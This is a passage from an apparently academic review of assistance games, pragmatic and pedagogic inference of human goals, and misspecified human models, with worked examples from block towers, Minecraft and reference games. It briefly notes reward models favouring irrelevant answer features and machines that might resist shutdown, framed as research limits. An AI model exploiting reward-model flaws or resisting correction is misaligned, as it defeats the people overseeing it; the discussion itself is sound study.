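$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{4/3 - 2/3}} \approx 0.34$$

After a top placement, the robot is certain that the person wants the tall shape. A side block is worth 2 and a top block 0, so it slips and places a second block on top with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. These two probabilities give the values to a person who anticipates the robot's response:

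| Person places | Low shape wanted | Tall shape wanted |
|---|---|---|
| side | 2 × 0.34 = **0.68** | 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 |
| top | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 | 2 × 0.88 = **1.76** |

Somebody who wants the low shape should still place the block at the side. Somebody who wants the tall shape is no longer indifferent and should place it on top, because this removes the robot's uncertainty about the goal and makes it less likely to make a mistake afterwards.

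A pragmatic robot that expects this person to choose reliably can therefore treat a side placement as proof of the low shape. It then places its own block at the side, and the pair earn 2. This works for any b strictly between 0 and 1, even 0.01.

The opposite convention, in which a top block meant the low shape, would earn at most 0 when the person wanted the low shape. The tower is therefore easier than the game with the red and blue buttons, where either convention works.

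The signal depends on the slips of the literal robot, which exists only in the calculation. If that robot never slipped, both of the person's actions would be worth 0 under the low shape and 2 under the tall one, so the person would again have no reason to prefer either action. When slips are rare, the differences in value are tiny. At β^R = 10, the better action is worth only about 0.0025 points more.

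A perfectly rational person would act on any difference, however small, but real people wouldn't. The paper's formulas show what this means for a pragmatic robot that allows for mistakes. Write β^H for the reliability it expects of the person. Starting from a belief of 20% in the low shape, its belief after a side placement would be:

| Expected reliability of the person | Literal robot slips often (β^R = 1) | Literal robot slips rarely (β^R = 5) |
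|---|---|---|
| β^H = 5 | 71% | 26% |
| β^H = 10 | 95% | 33% |
| β^H = 100 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

In the top right cell, a pragmatic robot learns less than the 33% that a literal robot expecting perfect choices would reach. Lazarski and Fisac show that when b is below 1/3, β^H has to grow exponentially with β^R for the signal to remain clear. An engineer can avoid the problem by making the imagined robot very noisy, since β^R is a free setting and doesn't have to describe a real machine.

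### When one round is enough

The tower belongs to a class of games that Lazarski and Fisac call *action-separable*. A game is in this class, for a given state and belief, if it meets two conditions as both noise parameters grow without limit:

1. The signals are disjoint. An action that is best for the level-2 person under one goal is never best for them under another.
2. The signals are free. After any of these actions, the pair can still earn as much as they could have if the machine had known the goal all along. In symbols,

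$$\max_{a^R} Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = V^O(s; \theta)$$

where V^O(s; θ) is the most that two fully informed players could earn from state s.

According to the theorem, the level-2 person and the level-3 machine in such a game form an optimal pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium of the whole game, however long it lasts.

Since the signals are disjoint, the machine is certain of the goal after one action. Sending them loses no reward, so the pair then earn as much as two fully informed players would, which is the maximum possible for every goal. They share one reward, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The assumption that the machine would know the goal after one turn is therefore correct here.

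The resulting algorithm, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response*, checks whether a game qualifies and solves it if it does:

1. Work out how a literal person would act under each goal.
2. For each action the person could take, work out the literal machine's belief and its noisy response.
3. For each goal, find the action or actions that are best for a person who anticipates that response.
4. If two goals share a best action, or if one of these actions costs the pair any reward, report that the game doesn't qualify.
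5. Otherwise, return the table that links actions to goals. The machine looks up the person's action, reads off the goal and helps with it.

The running time is proportional to |Θ| × |A^H| × |A^R|. With 10 goals and 3 actions for each player, that product is 90, while the coordinator in the original reduction has 177,147 choices on a single turn. The algorithm also needs the fully informed values Q^O and V^O, but finding them is an ordinary planning problem that doesn't involve beliefs.

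### How many games qualify?

The class is narrow. Disjoint signals require at least as many actions as goals, so a person who can only place a block at the side or on top can signal two shapes but not three. The office-supplies game, the example that launched assistance games, is outside the class. Its signals are not disjoint, because people with θ = 0.49 and θ = 0.50 both make a mixed pair. It also fails the cost test, because the person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 to make that pair.

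The lava map and the two buttons also fail, because a literal person in those games chooses at random regardless of their goal. The literal machine therefore responds the same way to both actions, so the anticipating person has no reason to prefer either.

Lazarski and Fisac leave games with partly overlapping signals to future work. Such a signal would narrow down the possible goals without identifying one, and the machine would again have to plan over several turns. Their demonstration uses the two-shape tower, worked out over a range of beliefs and noise levels with no human participants.

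AI safety researchers usually call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In the paper's title, the word means only that the person can redirect the machine within one step, whichever goal it previously rated more likely. The result doesn't cover a machine that has ruled out the true goal, or one with a reason to resist being switched off. It also depends on the person choosing their block as a signal. A literal person who wants the tall shape will place theirs at the side half the time and get the low one.

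Within those limits, the result is useful because an engineer can run a quick check before the robot acts and use the full solution if the check succeeds. Most of the tasks people want help with probably fail the check and need another method.

### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

The largest of these games has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house, but the assistant does not. Each correct placement or break by either player earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 positions, with ten types of block (counting air), and each player has over 20,000 possible actions, far too few to give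 each house its own signal.

Laidlaw and colleagues make the game manageable by fixing a model of the person in advance. The machine can then treat the person as part of its environment, as in Fern and colleagues' earlier model of assistance, and look for its best response to that fixed model.

Even this was too hard for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. After much tuning, it built 7% of the house.

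AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. This search requires knowing the reward for each move and what happens next. In the building game, the reward depends on the hidden blueprint and what happens next depends on the person, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both, along with the assistant's best move and the value of the situation.

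The network predicts which type of block belongs at each of the 1,100 positions, without listing the possible houses. This takes 11,000 probabilities. The approximate belief takes much less computation than the exact beliefs that Malik and colleagues planned over, but the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be optimal.

These are averages over 1,000 unfamiliar houses, with a simulated person who imitates human builders:

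| Assistant | Share of house finished | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

The researchers also tested the assistant with 16 people, each of whom built the same house several times. People needed significantly fewer actions with its help than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

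The choice of simulated person mattered a lot. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, including one trained by PPO to be roughly Boltzmann-rational. That model was the worst at predicting what people did. It also built much too fast, finishing 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Assistants trained with this model or with an AlphaZero builder did worst when paired with the other models.

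The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of real players with some planning. The researchers used one of these models for the study with people. It finished 26% of a house in three minutes and 91% in twenty, close to the human figures of 25% and 95%. The Boltzmann model, the usual choice in this field, did poorly here, which is a reason to be cautious about results based only on simulated people.

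### Letting both sides learn

AssistanceZero's simulated person doesn't learn while the machine trains. In the repeated games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, both players learn, and they can reach about 63% of the best possible reward without first agreeing on a strategy. The method behind that guarantee also deals with the number of strategies.

If the person has 10 possible preferences and both players have 10 actions, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The researchers first reduce this by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item pairs one of the person's actions with the assistant's response, such as "point at the kettle, get tea". The person then picks the best item for the day's preference. For a menu S and a preference θ, the value is

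$$V_\theta(S) = \max_{(a^H,\, a^R)\,\in\, S} r(a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

That leaves 10¹⁰ menus, still too many to check one by one. But a new item adds at least as much value to a short menu as to a longer one that includes everything on the short one. Somebody who can already order tea and coffee gains less from a third drink than somebody who can order nothing. Functions with this property are called *submodular*, and efficient approximate methods for maximizing them guarantee at least 1 − 1/e of the best value, which is where the 63% comes from.

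The person has to do the two-sided reasoning, planning for both players. The assistant doesn't need a model of the person. It keeps a separate learner for each of the person's actions and adjusts its response according to the reward it receives.

The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Someone who stops liking tea because yesterday's cup was bad breaks this condition. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what the players can learn when preferences respond to earlier rounds.

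### Do the large models contain a teacher?

In the formal description of the Minecraft game, the person's policy depends on the state and the goal, but not on the machine's belief. Laidlaw and colleagues say they assume this for simplicity, and cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. However, the 2016 result lets the person's policy depend on the machine's belief as well, and this dependence makes teaching possible.

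The trained models are less strict. They have a memory of earlier moves, and the best ones learned from recordings of five people over 18 episodes, half of which had an experienced player as the helper. If those people placed a block early to show the helper what they had in mind, these models could have copied the habit.

The published figures give a rough check on this. The researchers scored each model by how badly it predicted people's moves, so lower is better. A model trained on people building alone scored 2.11 on people building alone and 2.15 on people with a helper. A model trained on people with a helper scored 2.13 and 2.06 on the same two groups. This suggests that people build slightly differently when they have help, but the gaps are small, and people would also build differently simply because somebody else had already built part of the wall.

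Laidlaw and colleagues say their assistant shows an understanding of pragmatic communication. Its response to corrections doesn't establish this, since a literal machine could learn the same thing from them. A person who breaks a block because it's in the wrong place shows a literal observer that the wall is too high, whether or not they mean to. A better test would use an action that makes sense only as a message, such as a person waiting in Malik and colleagues' kitchen when they could have added an ingredient.

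Conversation gives a simulated person more opportunity to teach. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending their approach to chatbots by prompting a language model to act as a person with a particular task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes such a system, which decides when to ask a user what they mean. The simulated user's replies can depend on the whole conversation, including what the assistant has just misunderstood. The assistant plans with one user model and is tested with another, so it can't succeed merely by having a perfect model of its partner. But the user's policy is still fixed while the assistant plans. Whether that user teaches depends on what the language model has learned from human writing and on how the researchers prompt it.

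People may also stop behaving as a fixed model predicts. For instance, after watching the Minecraft assistant correct a whole wall, a builder might start breaking one block and leaving the rest to the assistant. The current model was fitted to recordings in which the only helpers were other people. Recording people with the finished assistant and refitting the model would show whether their behavior changes.

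## What if the machine misjudges whether the person is teaching?

Refitting a machine's model to new recordings can keep it up to date with people in general, but the machine still has to judge whether the person in front of it is teaching. It can mistake a lesson for ordinary behaviour, or ordinary behaviour for a lesson. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake does less harm, and concluded that it is probably safer to build a literal machine, which assumes the person is not teaching.

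### A ranking in three lines

Their argument covers any game in which the person and the machine share one payoff. Write U(H, R) for the average payoff when the person follows policy H and the machine follows policy R. The subscript L marks the literal person and the literal machine, and P marks the pedagogic person and the pragmatic machine. Then

$$U(H_P, R_P) \;\ge\; U(H_P, R_L) \;\ge\; U(H_L, R_L) \;\ge\; U(H_L, R_P)$$

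The proof needs one line for each inequality:

1. R_P is the best response to H_P, so R_L can't do better with a pedagogic person.
2. H_P does at least as well as H_L with a literal machine, because the pedagogic person chooses actions with that machine in mind.
3. R_L is the best response to H_L, so R_P can't do better with a literal person.

It follows that a literal machine with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pragmatic machine with a literal person.

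The proof relies on much weaker assumptions about the person than about the machine. The machine must respond perfectly to the kind of person it assumes, while the person must only do no worse than if they had ignored the machine. They can therefore be forgetful or biased, or fail to choose the best lesson. But some people could fall short of even this. If someone circles over orange tiles to show that the tiles are safe, and the machine concludes that they enjoy orange, they would do worse than if they had walked straight to the goal.

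The ranking is a limited guide to which machine to build, because the two mismatched pairs contain different people and an engineer can choose only the machine. That choice depends on how much each mistake worsens the result with a given person, which the inequalities don't measure. They do show that both machines do worst with a literal person, and that in this worst case the literal machine does at least as well as the other.

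### Checking the ranking on the tower of blocks

In Lazarski and Fisac's block game, the person places one block and the machine places the last. The game is small enough to check by hand. Suppose 20% of people want the low shape, the machine is given this figure, and everybody's choices are nearly perfect. Neither paper works out the four payoffs, but they follow from the game's rewards.

As before, the literal machine always ends up with the tall shape, while the pragmatic one takes a side block to mean the low shape. A pedagogic person who wants the tall shape starts with the top block, but a literal person who wants it may start with either block.

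| Person | Machine | Low shape wanted | Tall shape wanted | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = **2** |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = **1.6** |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = **1.6** |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = **1.2** |

The 1 in the bottom row is an average. Half the time, the literal person starts the tall shape with a side block, the machine mistakes this for a request for the low shape, and the pair earn 0 instead of 2.

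The payoffs are in the order the proof requires, but a literal machine loses 0.4 when the person is teaching, and a pragmatic machine loses the same amount when the person isn't. So an engineer who thinks a user is equally likely to be teaching or not has no reason here to prefer either machine.

The tie depends on 20% of people wanting the low shape. If that share is b, and b is below 1/3, wrongly assuming a literal person causes a loss of 2b and wrongly assuming a teacher causes a loss of 1 − 3b. At b = 0.3 the losses are 0.6 and 0.1, so the pragmatic machine is better if more than one user in seven teaches. At b = 0.01 they are 0.02 and 0.97, so the pragmatic machine is better only if more than about 98% of users teach. The ranking holds in both cases, although the best machine is different.

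Reading a teacher literally can reduce success more than reading a literal person as a teacher, even though it sounds safer. In Malik and colleagues' simulated kitchen, among machines that allowed for slips, the first mistake lowered the success rate by 22 percentage points and the second lowered it by 7.

Hadfield-Menell describes a wider test in that kitchen with ten kinds of simulated people. They differed in how reliably they chose good actions, and half were also biased towards waiting. Teams were much more successful when the person taught, and the person's other failings then did less damage. So whether people teach seems to matter more than whether the machine has the right idea about them.

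### Testing the machines on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan also tested both machines on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' grid with coloured tiles, where some of the 60 participants only did the task and others were teaching. Each machine saw a demonstration and picked the most likely of the eight possible reward functions. The score was how often it picked the true one.

The pragmatic machine assumed that the person gives some weight κ to teaching. For both machines, the researchers used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to match human demonstrations best, so the pragmatic machine had about as good a model of teaching as was available at the time.

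As the theory predicts, the pragmatic machine was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal machine was with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal machine was also at least as accurate as the pragmatic one with the teaching group. Its lead was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that literal machines are better with teachers. But the pragmatic machine got no visible benefit from assuming that the people in this group were teaching, as they were supposed to be.

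The pragmatic machine outperformed the literal one when simulated people followed the pedagogic model exactly, so real teachers must have departed from the model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some members of the teaching group had simply done the task. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of that group better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. In a simulated population where 70% of people taught, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal machine's hardly changed.

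People may also switch between the pedagogic and literal policies. In a second model, a person followed the pedagogic policy with probability α at each step and the literal policy otherwise. The single value that best fitted the teaching group was α = 0.5, and with people simulated at that value, the pragmatic machine was still right 97% of the time. When α was fitted separately for each person, it was right 90% of the time. The individual values clustered towards 0 and 1, so α = 0.5 described few of the actual participants.

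Still, the mixture doesn't explain the result. Milli and Dragan point out that a pragmatic machine with 90% accuracy would have beaten the literal one. People must have differed from the model in some other way that hurt the pragmatic machine more, but Milli and Dragan could not identify it. The difference might resemble the unpredicted swerves in Ho and colleagues' first experiment.

These results come from one small grid with eight possible rewards, and the participants thought they were teaching another person. The results are a good reason to test a pragmatic machine on real people before relying on it, but weak evidence about how such machines would perform in other settings.

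### Why a better model of behaviour can infer worse

Giving the pragmatic machine a more accurate model of people did not make its guesses about the reward more accurate. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour, which predicted the teaching group's moves far better than either pure model. Even a mixture with 1% of one policy and 99% of the other was a large improvement, presumably because the pure models assigned almost no probability to some of the moves people made.

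They use a dataset of nine observations to show how this can happen. Say that each person wants either A or B and goes left, to the middle or right. Three people want A, and two of them go left and one to the middle. Six people want B, and two of them go to the middle and four right. Here are two models of how they choose:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, person wants A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
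| Model 1, person wants B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, person wants A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, person wants B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. Given what each person wants, it assigns the nine choices a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033. Model 2 assigns them (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, so its predictions are four times worse by this measure.

Now let a machine infer what each person wants, starting from a 50% belief in each goal. Under both models, going left proves that someone wants A and going right proves that they want B. Only the three people in the middle are in doubt, one of whom wants A and two B. With model 1, the machine gives each person's true goal a probability of 1/2. With model 2, it gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3. The probabilities of getting all the goals right are therefore

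$$\text{Model 1: } \left(\tfrac12\right)^3 = 0.125 \qquad\qquad \text{Model 2: } \tfrac13 \times \left(\tfrac23\right)^2 \approx 0.148$$

The model that predicts worse infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but only two people who want B are in the middle.)

Model 2 does well because its error happens to offset another one. The machine starts out giving A and B a 50% chance each, although twice as many people want B as want A. Model 2 makes up for this by overstating how often people who want B go to the middle. If the machine started with the true proportions, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. On average, no model infers better than an exactly correct one with correct starting beliefs.

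The problem remains even without a mistaken starting belief, because nobody has an exactly right model of people. Much of what people do has nothing to do with their goals. Suppose one model predicts very well how fast people walk but is a little wrong about their routes, while another predicts speed badly but is right about routes. The first may well predict the recordings better overall. But if speed doesn't depend on the goal, it cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the second model will be better at working out where people want to go.

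Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly for inference, though this is harder to compute because each adjustment to a model involves every reward the person might have.

A related gap appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. They fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model can predict existing labels well and still be unreliable for the answers that training steers the chatbot toward.

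*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the learned reward as a weighted sum of how acceptable an answer really is and some irrelevant feature that the ratings happened to favour. If each has a weight of one half, a short answer with 0.9 for acceptability and 0 for the feature gets a reward of 0.45. A long-winded answer with 0.5 for acceptability and 1 for the feature gets 0.75, so training pushes the chatbot towards the worse answer.

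### Does a pragmatic machine give people more control?

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac briefly reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic machine responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. People therefore have more control over the outcome.

The tower with b = 0.2 supports this, because people can get either shape from the pragmatic machine but only the tall one from the literal machine.

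But the payoffs measure what people do get, and by that standard literal people are worse off with the pragmatic machine, at 1.2 instead of 1.6. Those who want the low shape gain 2 points without having to think about the machine, since only a side block suits them. Those who want the tall shape lose 1 point on average, and there are four times as many of them:

$$0.2 \times 2 \;-\; 0.8 \times 1 \;=\; -0.4$$

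They could avoid the loss by always starting with the top block, if somebody told them to. One sentence of instruction would be enough in this game. In a game with many goals and actions, people would need to know much more about how the machine interprets what they do before they could use the extra control.

If b is above 1/3, the literal machine also takes a side block as a request for the low shape. The two machines then do the same thing, so the pragmatic one adds neither control nor risk.

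The reply is stronger when the machine is wrong about what people want. Suppose half of them want the low shape, but the machine still starts by assuming that 20% do. The literal machine builds the tall shape every time and earns 1 on average, with or without teaching. The pragmatic machine earns 1.5 with literal people and 2 with pedagogic ones. It now does better with both kinds of people, and it earns more with a literal person than the literal machine does with a pedagogic one.

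This reverses Milli and Dragan's ranking without contradicting their proof. A literal machine that starts from the wrong belief isn't giving its best response, so the proof doesn't apply to it. In this example, the pragmatic machine does better with literal people whenever more than a third of them want the low shape. An engineer who is confident about how people choose, but unsure what they want, has some reason to side with Lazarski and Fisac.

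### People who expect too much of the machine

People can also misjudge how a machine will interpret them. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) simulates a game in which a speaker describes one of several pictures and a listener must pick it out. The speaker can name the picture's shape, colour or both. One speaker plans for a literal listener, and another plans for a pragmatic listener, who can work out what a shorter description must mean.

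This table shows how often the listener picked the right picture out of five:

| | Speaker plans for a literal listener | Speaker plans for a pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Pragmatic listener | 85.6% | 81.2% |

Changing the speaker made a difference of four or five percentage points, compared with less than one for changing the listener. Both listeners did better with the speaker who expected less of them, although Naszádi and colleagues had thought matched levels of reasoning would work best.

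That speaker used slightly longer descriptions, averaging 1.24 words instead of 1.09. The extra words helped because the listeners had not learned the vocabulary perfectly. The more sophisticated speaker planned for a listener who had. On accuracy alone, then, thinking further ahead made the speaker worse, which is exactly what Milli and Dragan's proof assumes won't happen. (The simulation charges speakers for each word, so the shorter messages did save something.)

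Both speakers choose their words for the listener, so neither is a literal person as the ranking uses the term. The results don't show what happens when a pragmatic machine listens to somebody who isn't trying to communicate.

Pragmatic reasoning did help when listeners used it while still learning the words. Those listeners reached 84.8% after lessons from the plainer speaker, compared with 80.7% for literal learners. After lessons from the more sophisticated speaker, the figures were 83.2% and 79.1%. Both kinds of learner did better with the plainer speaker.

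Milli and Dragan similarly suggest that engineers could put less effort into machines that work out people's intentions and more into machines that people find easy to teach. Machines that are easy to teach may also be simpler.

### Can behaviour reveal who is teaching?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a machine can't use behaviour alone to settle questions like whether somebody is teaching. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The machine sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to work out R and p from it.

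At least three absurd explanations fit any behaviour perfectly. For somebody who makes tea every morning, they are:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces tea-making whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward for each movement they happen to make, and their planner simply takes the highest reward available at that moment.
- The person gets a penalty for each of those movements, and their planner always picks the worst action.

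A machine that accepted the last explanation would conclude that it should keep this person away from tea. Watching the person in more kitchens doesn't rule that explanation out.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The programs for the absurd pairs are hardly longer than one that describes only the behaviour, while a program that realistically describes somebody's biases and wishes is longer. Any realistic account also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the person has the opposite wishes and plans to thwart them. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the true explanation could be the shortest.

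In their view, the machine needs *normative assumptions* about people that it can't get from observation. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

Literal and pedagogic people have different planners. Someone who walks in circles over orange tiles may be a literal person who enjoys it, or may be teaching. One way to tell is to observe the person when nobody is learning from them. If they stop circling, they were probably teaching.

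Even this test assumes that people want the same things with and without an audience. That seems safe for coloured tiles, but it's less clear for the participants in Treiman and colleagues' experiments, who kept rejecting unfair splits after their answers had stopped training anything. They may have kept teaching out of habit or come to care more about fairness.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

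A model of people will always have some errors, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as those errors grow. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, as in steering. For any model of the person and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as you like, but whose reward the machine gets badly wrong, even though every demonstrated action was the most likely one for that person. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. The researchers construct this person by giving people with one particular reward an odd attraction to exactly the actions the machine happened to see. They consider this unlikely to arise in practice.

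The encouraging result rules such people out by assuming that the probability of each action depends smoothly on the reward and has a single peak. More precisely, its logarithm has to curve downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. The error in the inferred reward is then at most proportional to the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \theta_{\text{inferred}} - \theta_{\text{true}} \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{true}} \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{model}}\big)\Big]$$

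The divergence D_KL on the right measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions, averaged over the states the person visits.

Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people with various biases, and on ten real people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft. They misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the machine's model of the pilot was changed from near-perfect to more like these people, its estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved.

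None of these people was teaching, but the same divergence can be worked out for the walk across the park. Suppose grass is fine. A literal person uses the pavement half the time, and a pedagogic person uses it 1% of the time. If the machine expects a literal person and gets a teacher, the divergence is 0.64. If it expects a teacher and gets a literal person, the divergence is

$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.61$$

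A pragmatic machine that assigned zero probability to the pavement would have an infinite divergence. This may partly explain why pragmatic machines are fragile. Teachers concentrate on the few actions that make good signals, so if a machine wrongly assumes the person is teaching, its predictions are further off.

Teaching can also break the single-peak assumption. For example, a robot might set the heating to 20 degrees, and a person might wave at it whenever they want a very different temperature. They would wave if they wanted 15 or 25 degrees, but not if they wanted 20. The probability of waving therefore has two peaks, and the guarantee no longer applies.

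Skalse and Abate (2022) are more pessimistic in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They count a model of the person as robust to an error if the machine, given unlimited data, would still infer a reward equivalent to the true one, for example one with the same optimal policies. By this standard, a model that assumes the person is perfectly optimal is not robust to any error, while the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds.

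The definition helps show which teachers a literal machine can interpret correctly. A Boltzmann machine treats the most common action in each state as the best one. This works if the teacher usually does what is best for the task and occasionally adds a signal, but it fails if the teacher's usual action is the signal, as with the person in the office-supplies game who slightly prefers staples but makes a mixed pair.

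The warning about the discount factor also applies more widely. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that IRL is highly sensitive to errors in the model of the person. Much of the disagreement with Hong and colleagues probably comes from how much the machine has to learn. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, it had to learn a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate's 2022 framework allows any reward function, so the machine can be wrong in far more ways.

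A bound can also be proportional and still be too loose to help. One of Hong and colleagues' results bounds the divergence when the machine is wrong about how much a person discounts the future. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, that bound is 100, while the divergences in the park were below 2.

Every model of a person is wrong somewhere, so engineers may do best to choose which errors their model makes. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly modeling an irrational person as Boltzmann-rational impairs inference much more than the irrationality itself does. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a small reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A machine that models this short-sightedness can allow for it, but one that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the two rewards are nearly equal.

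*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies machines that are wrong about which options a person had. In the most harmful cases, the machine treats the person's feedback as the worst they could have given and learns the opposite of what they want. Other errors do much less harm, so the paper suggests systematically erring towards those.

Tests could check what happens when the machine is wrong about whether a person is teaching, but they rarely do. *MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns from several kinds of feedback, was tested with a simulated person who is far noisier than the machine assumes. For comparisons between options, the person's β is 0.01, while the machine assumes 5. None of the four variations tested involves a person who teaches.

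A fuller test could look like the bandit simulations in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, which pair machines trained for each type of person with every other type. A machine trained to help someone who usually picks the option with the best record so far also helped four of the other five types. One trained for a nearly optimal player made things worse for five of the six types.

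## How are instructions understood when speakers think about listeners?

People can often just tell a machine what they want, which takes less effort than demonstrating it, but they leave out whatever they expect the listener to work out. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a guest who asks you to pass the fish when there are two fish dishes on the table. The guest probably means the one they can't reach. The word "fish" fits both dishes, so you have to think about why the guest asked to know which one to pass.

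### One word and two faces

*Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) puts this kind of reasoning into a formula, now known as the *rational speech act* model. It resembles the teaching model of Shafto and colleagues, with words in place of examples. A literal listener knows only what the words mean. A speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener assumes the words came from such a speaker.

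Suppose one face has glasses and another has glasses and a hat. The speaker has one of them in mind and can say only "glasses" or "hat". "Glasses" is true of both faces, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/2. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) uses a version of this example with a third face that has neither.

The speaker favours words that fit fewer faces. If |w| is the number of faces a word fits, then

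$$P(w \mid \text{face}) = \frac{1/|w|}{\sum_{w'} 1/|w'|}$$

where the sum covers the words that are true of the intended face. Someone who means the face without a hat has to say "glasses". Someone who means the other face says "glasses" with probability

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1} = \frac13$$

and "hat" otherwise. If both faces were equally likely beforehand, a pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" gives the face without a hat a probability of

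$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac13} = \frac34$$

In the general version, the speaker weighs how much a word tells the literal listener against how costly it is to say:

$$P_{\text{speaker}}(w \mid \text{face}) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{\text{literal}}(\text{face} \mid w) - \text{cost}(w)]\big)$$

Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and treat all words as equally costly. A larger α describes a speaker who picks the clearer word more reliably. At α = 4, the 3/4 rises to 94%. (Speakers can have other aims too, such as being polite.)

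The literal listener here is more naive than a literal machine that uses IRL, because it has no model of the speaker. The machine models the speaker as picking at random among the true words. Such a speaker says "glasses" only half the time when they mean the face with the hat, so the machine gives the other face a probability of 2/3. It picks the same face as the pragmatic listener without assuming that the speaker has thought about listeners.

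### Do people reason this way?

Frank and Goodman tested the model with 745 people online, most of whom saw a single set of three coloured shapes. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given shape, and the model's predictions correlated with their bets at 0.98. Another group bet on which shape a speaker meant by an unknown word. Their bets measured how much each shape stood out, and the researchers used them as the listener's prior. A third group bet on which shape a speaker meant by a real word, and the model's predictions with that prior correlated with their bets at 0.99.

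Sikos and colleagues found that this last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In about a third of the sets the word fitted only one shape, and in about 40% no amount of reasoning could identify the intended shape. Only about 17% allowed a pragmatic listener to single out a shape that a literal listener couldn't. In three new experiments, a model of a literal listener with the same kind of prior fitted people's answers as well as the rational speech act model did. The researchers concluded that people speak informatively in these games but rarely take this into account when they listen.

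They also reprint results from an earlier replication that look better for listeners. The set contained a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. When the word was unknown, 12% of people chose the green circle, 30% the green square and 58% the blue circle. Applying both models to those preferences gives these predictions for the green circle, the shape that has no clearer name:

| Word heard | Literal listener | Rational speech act model | People |
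|---|---|---|---|
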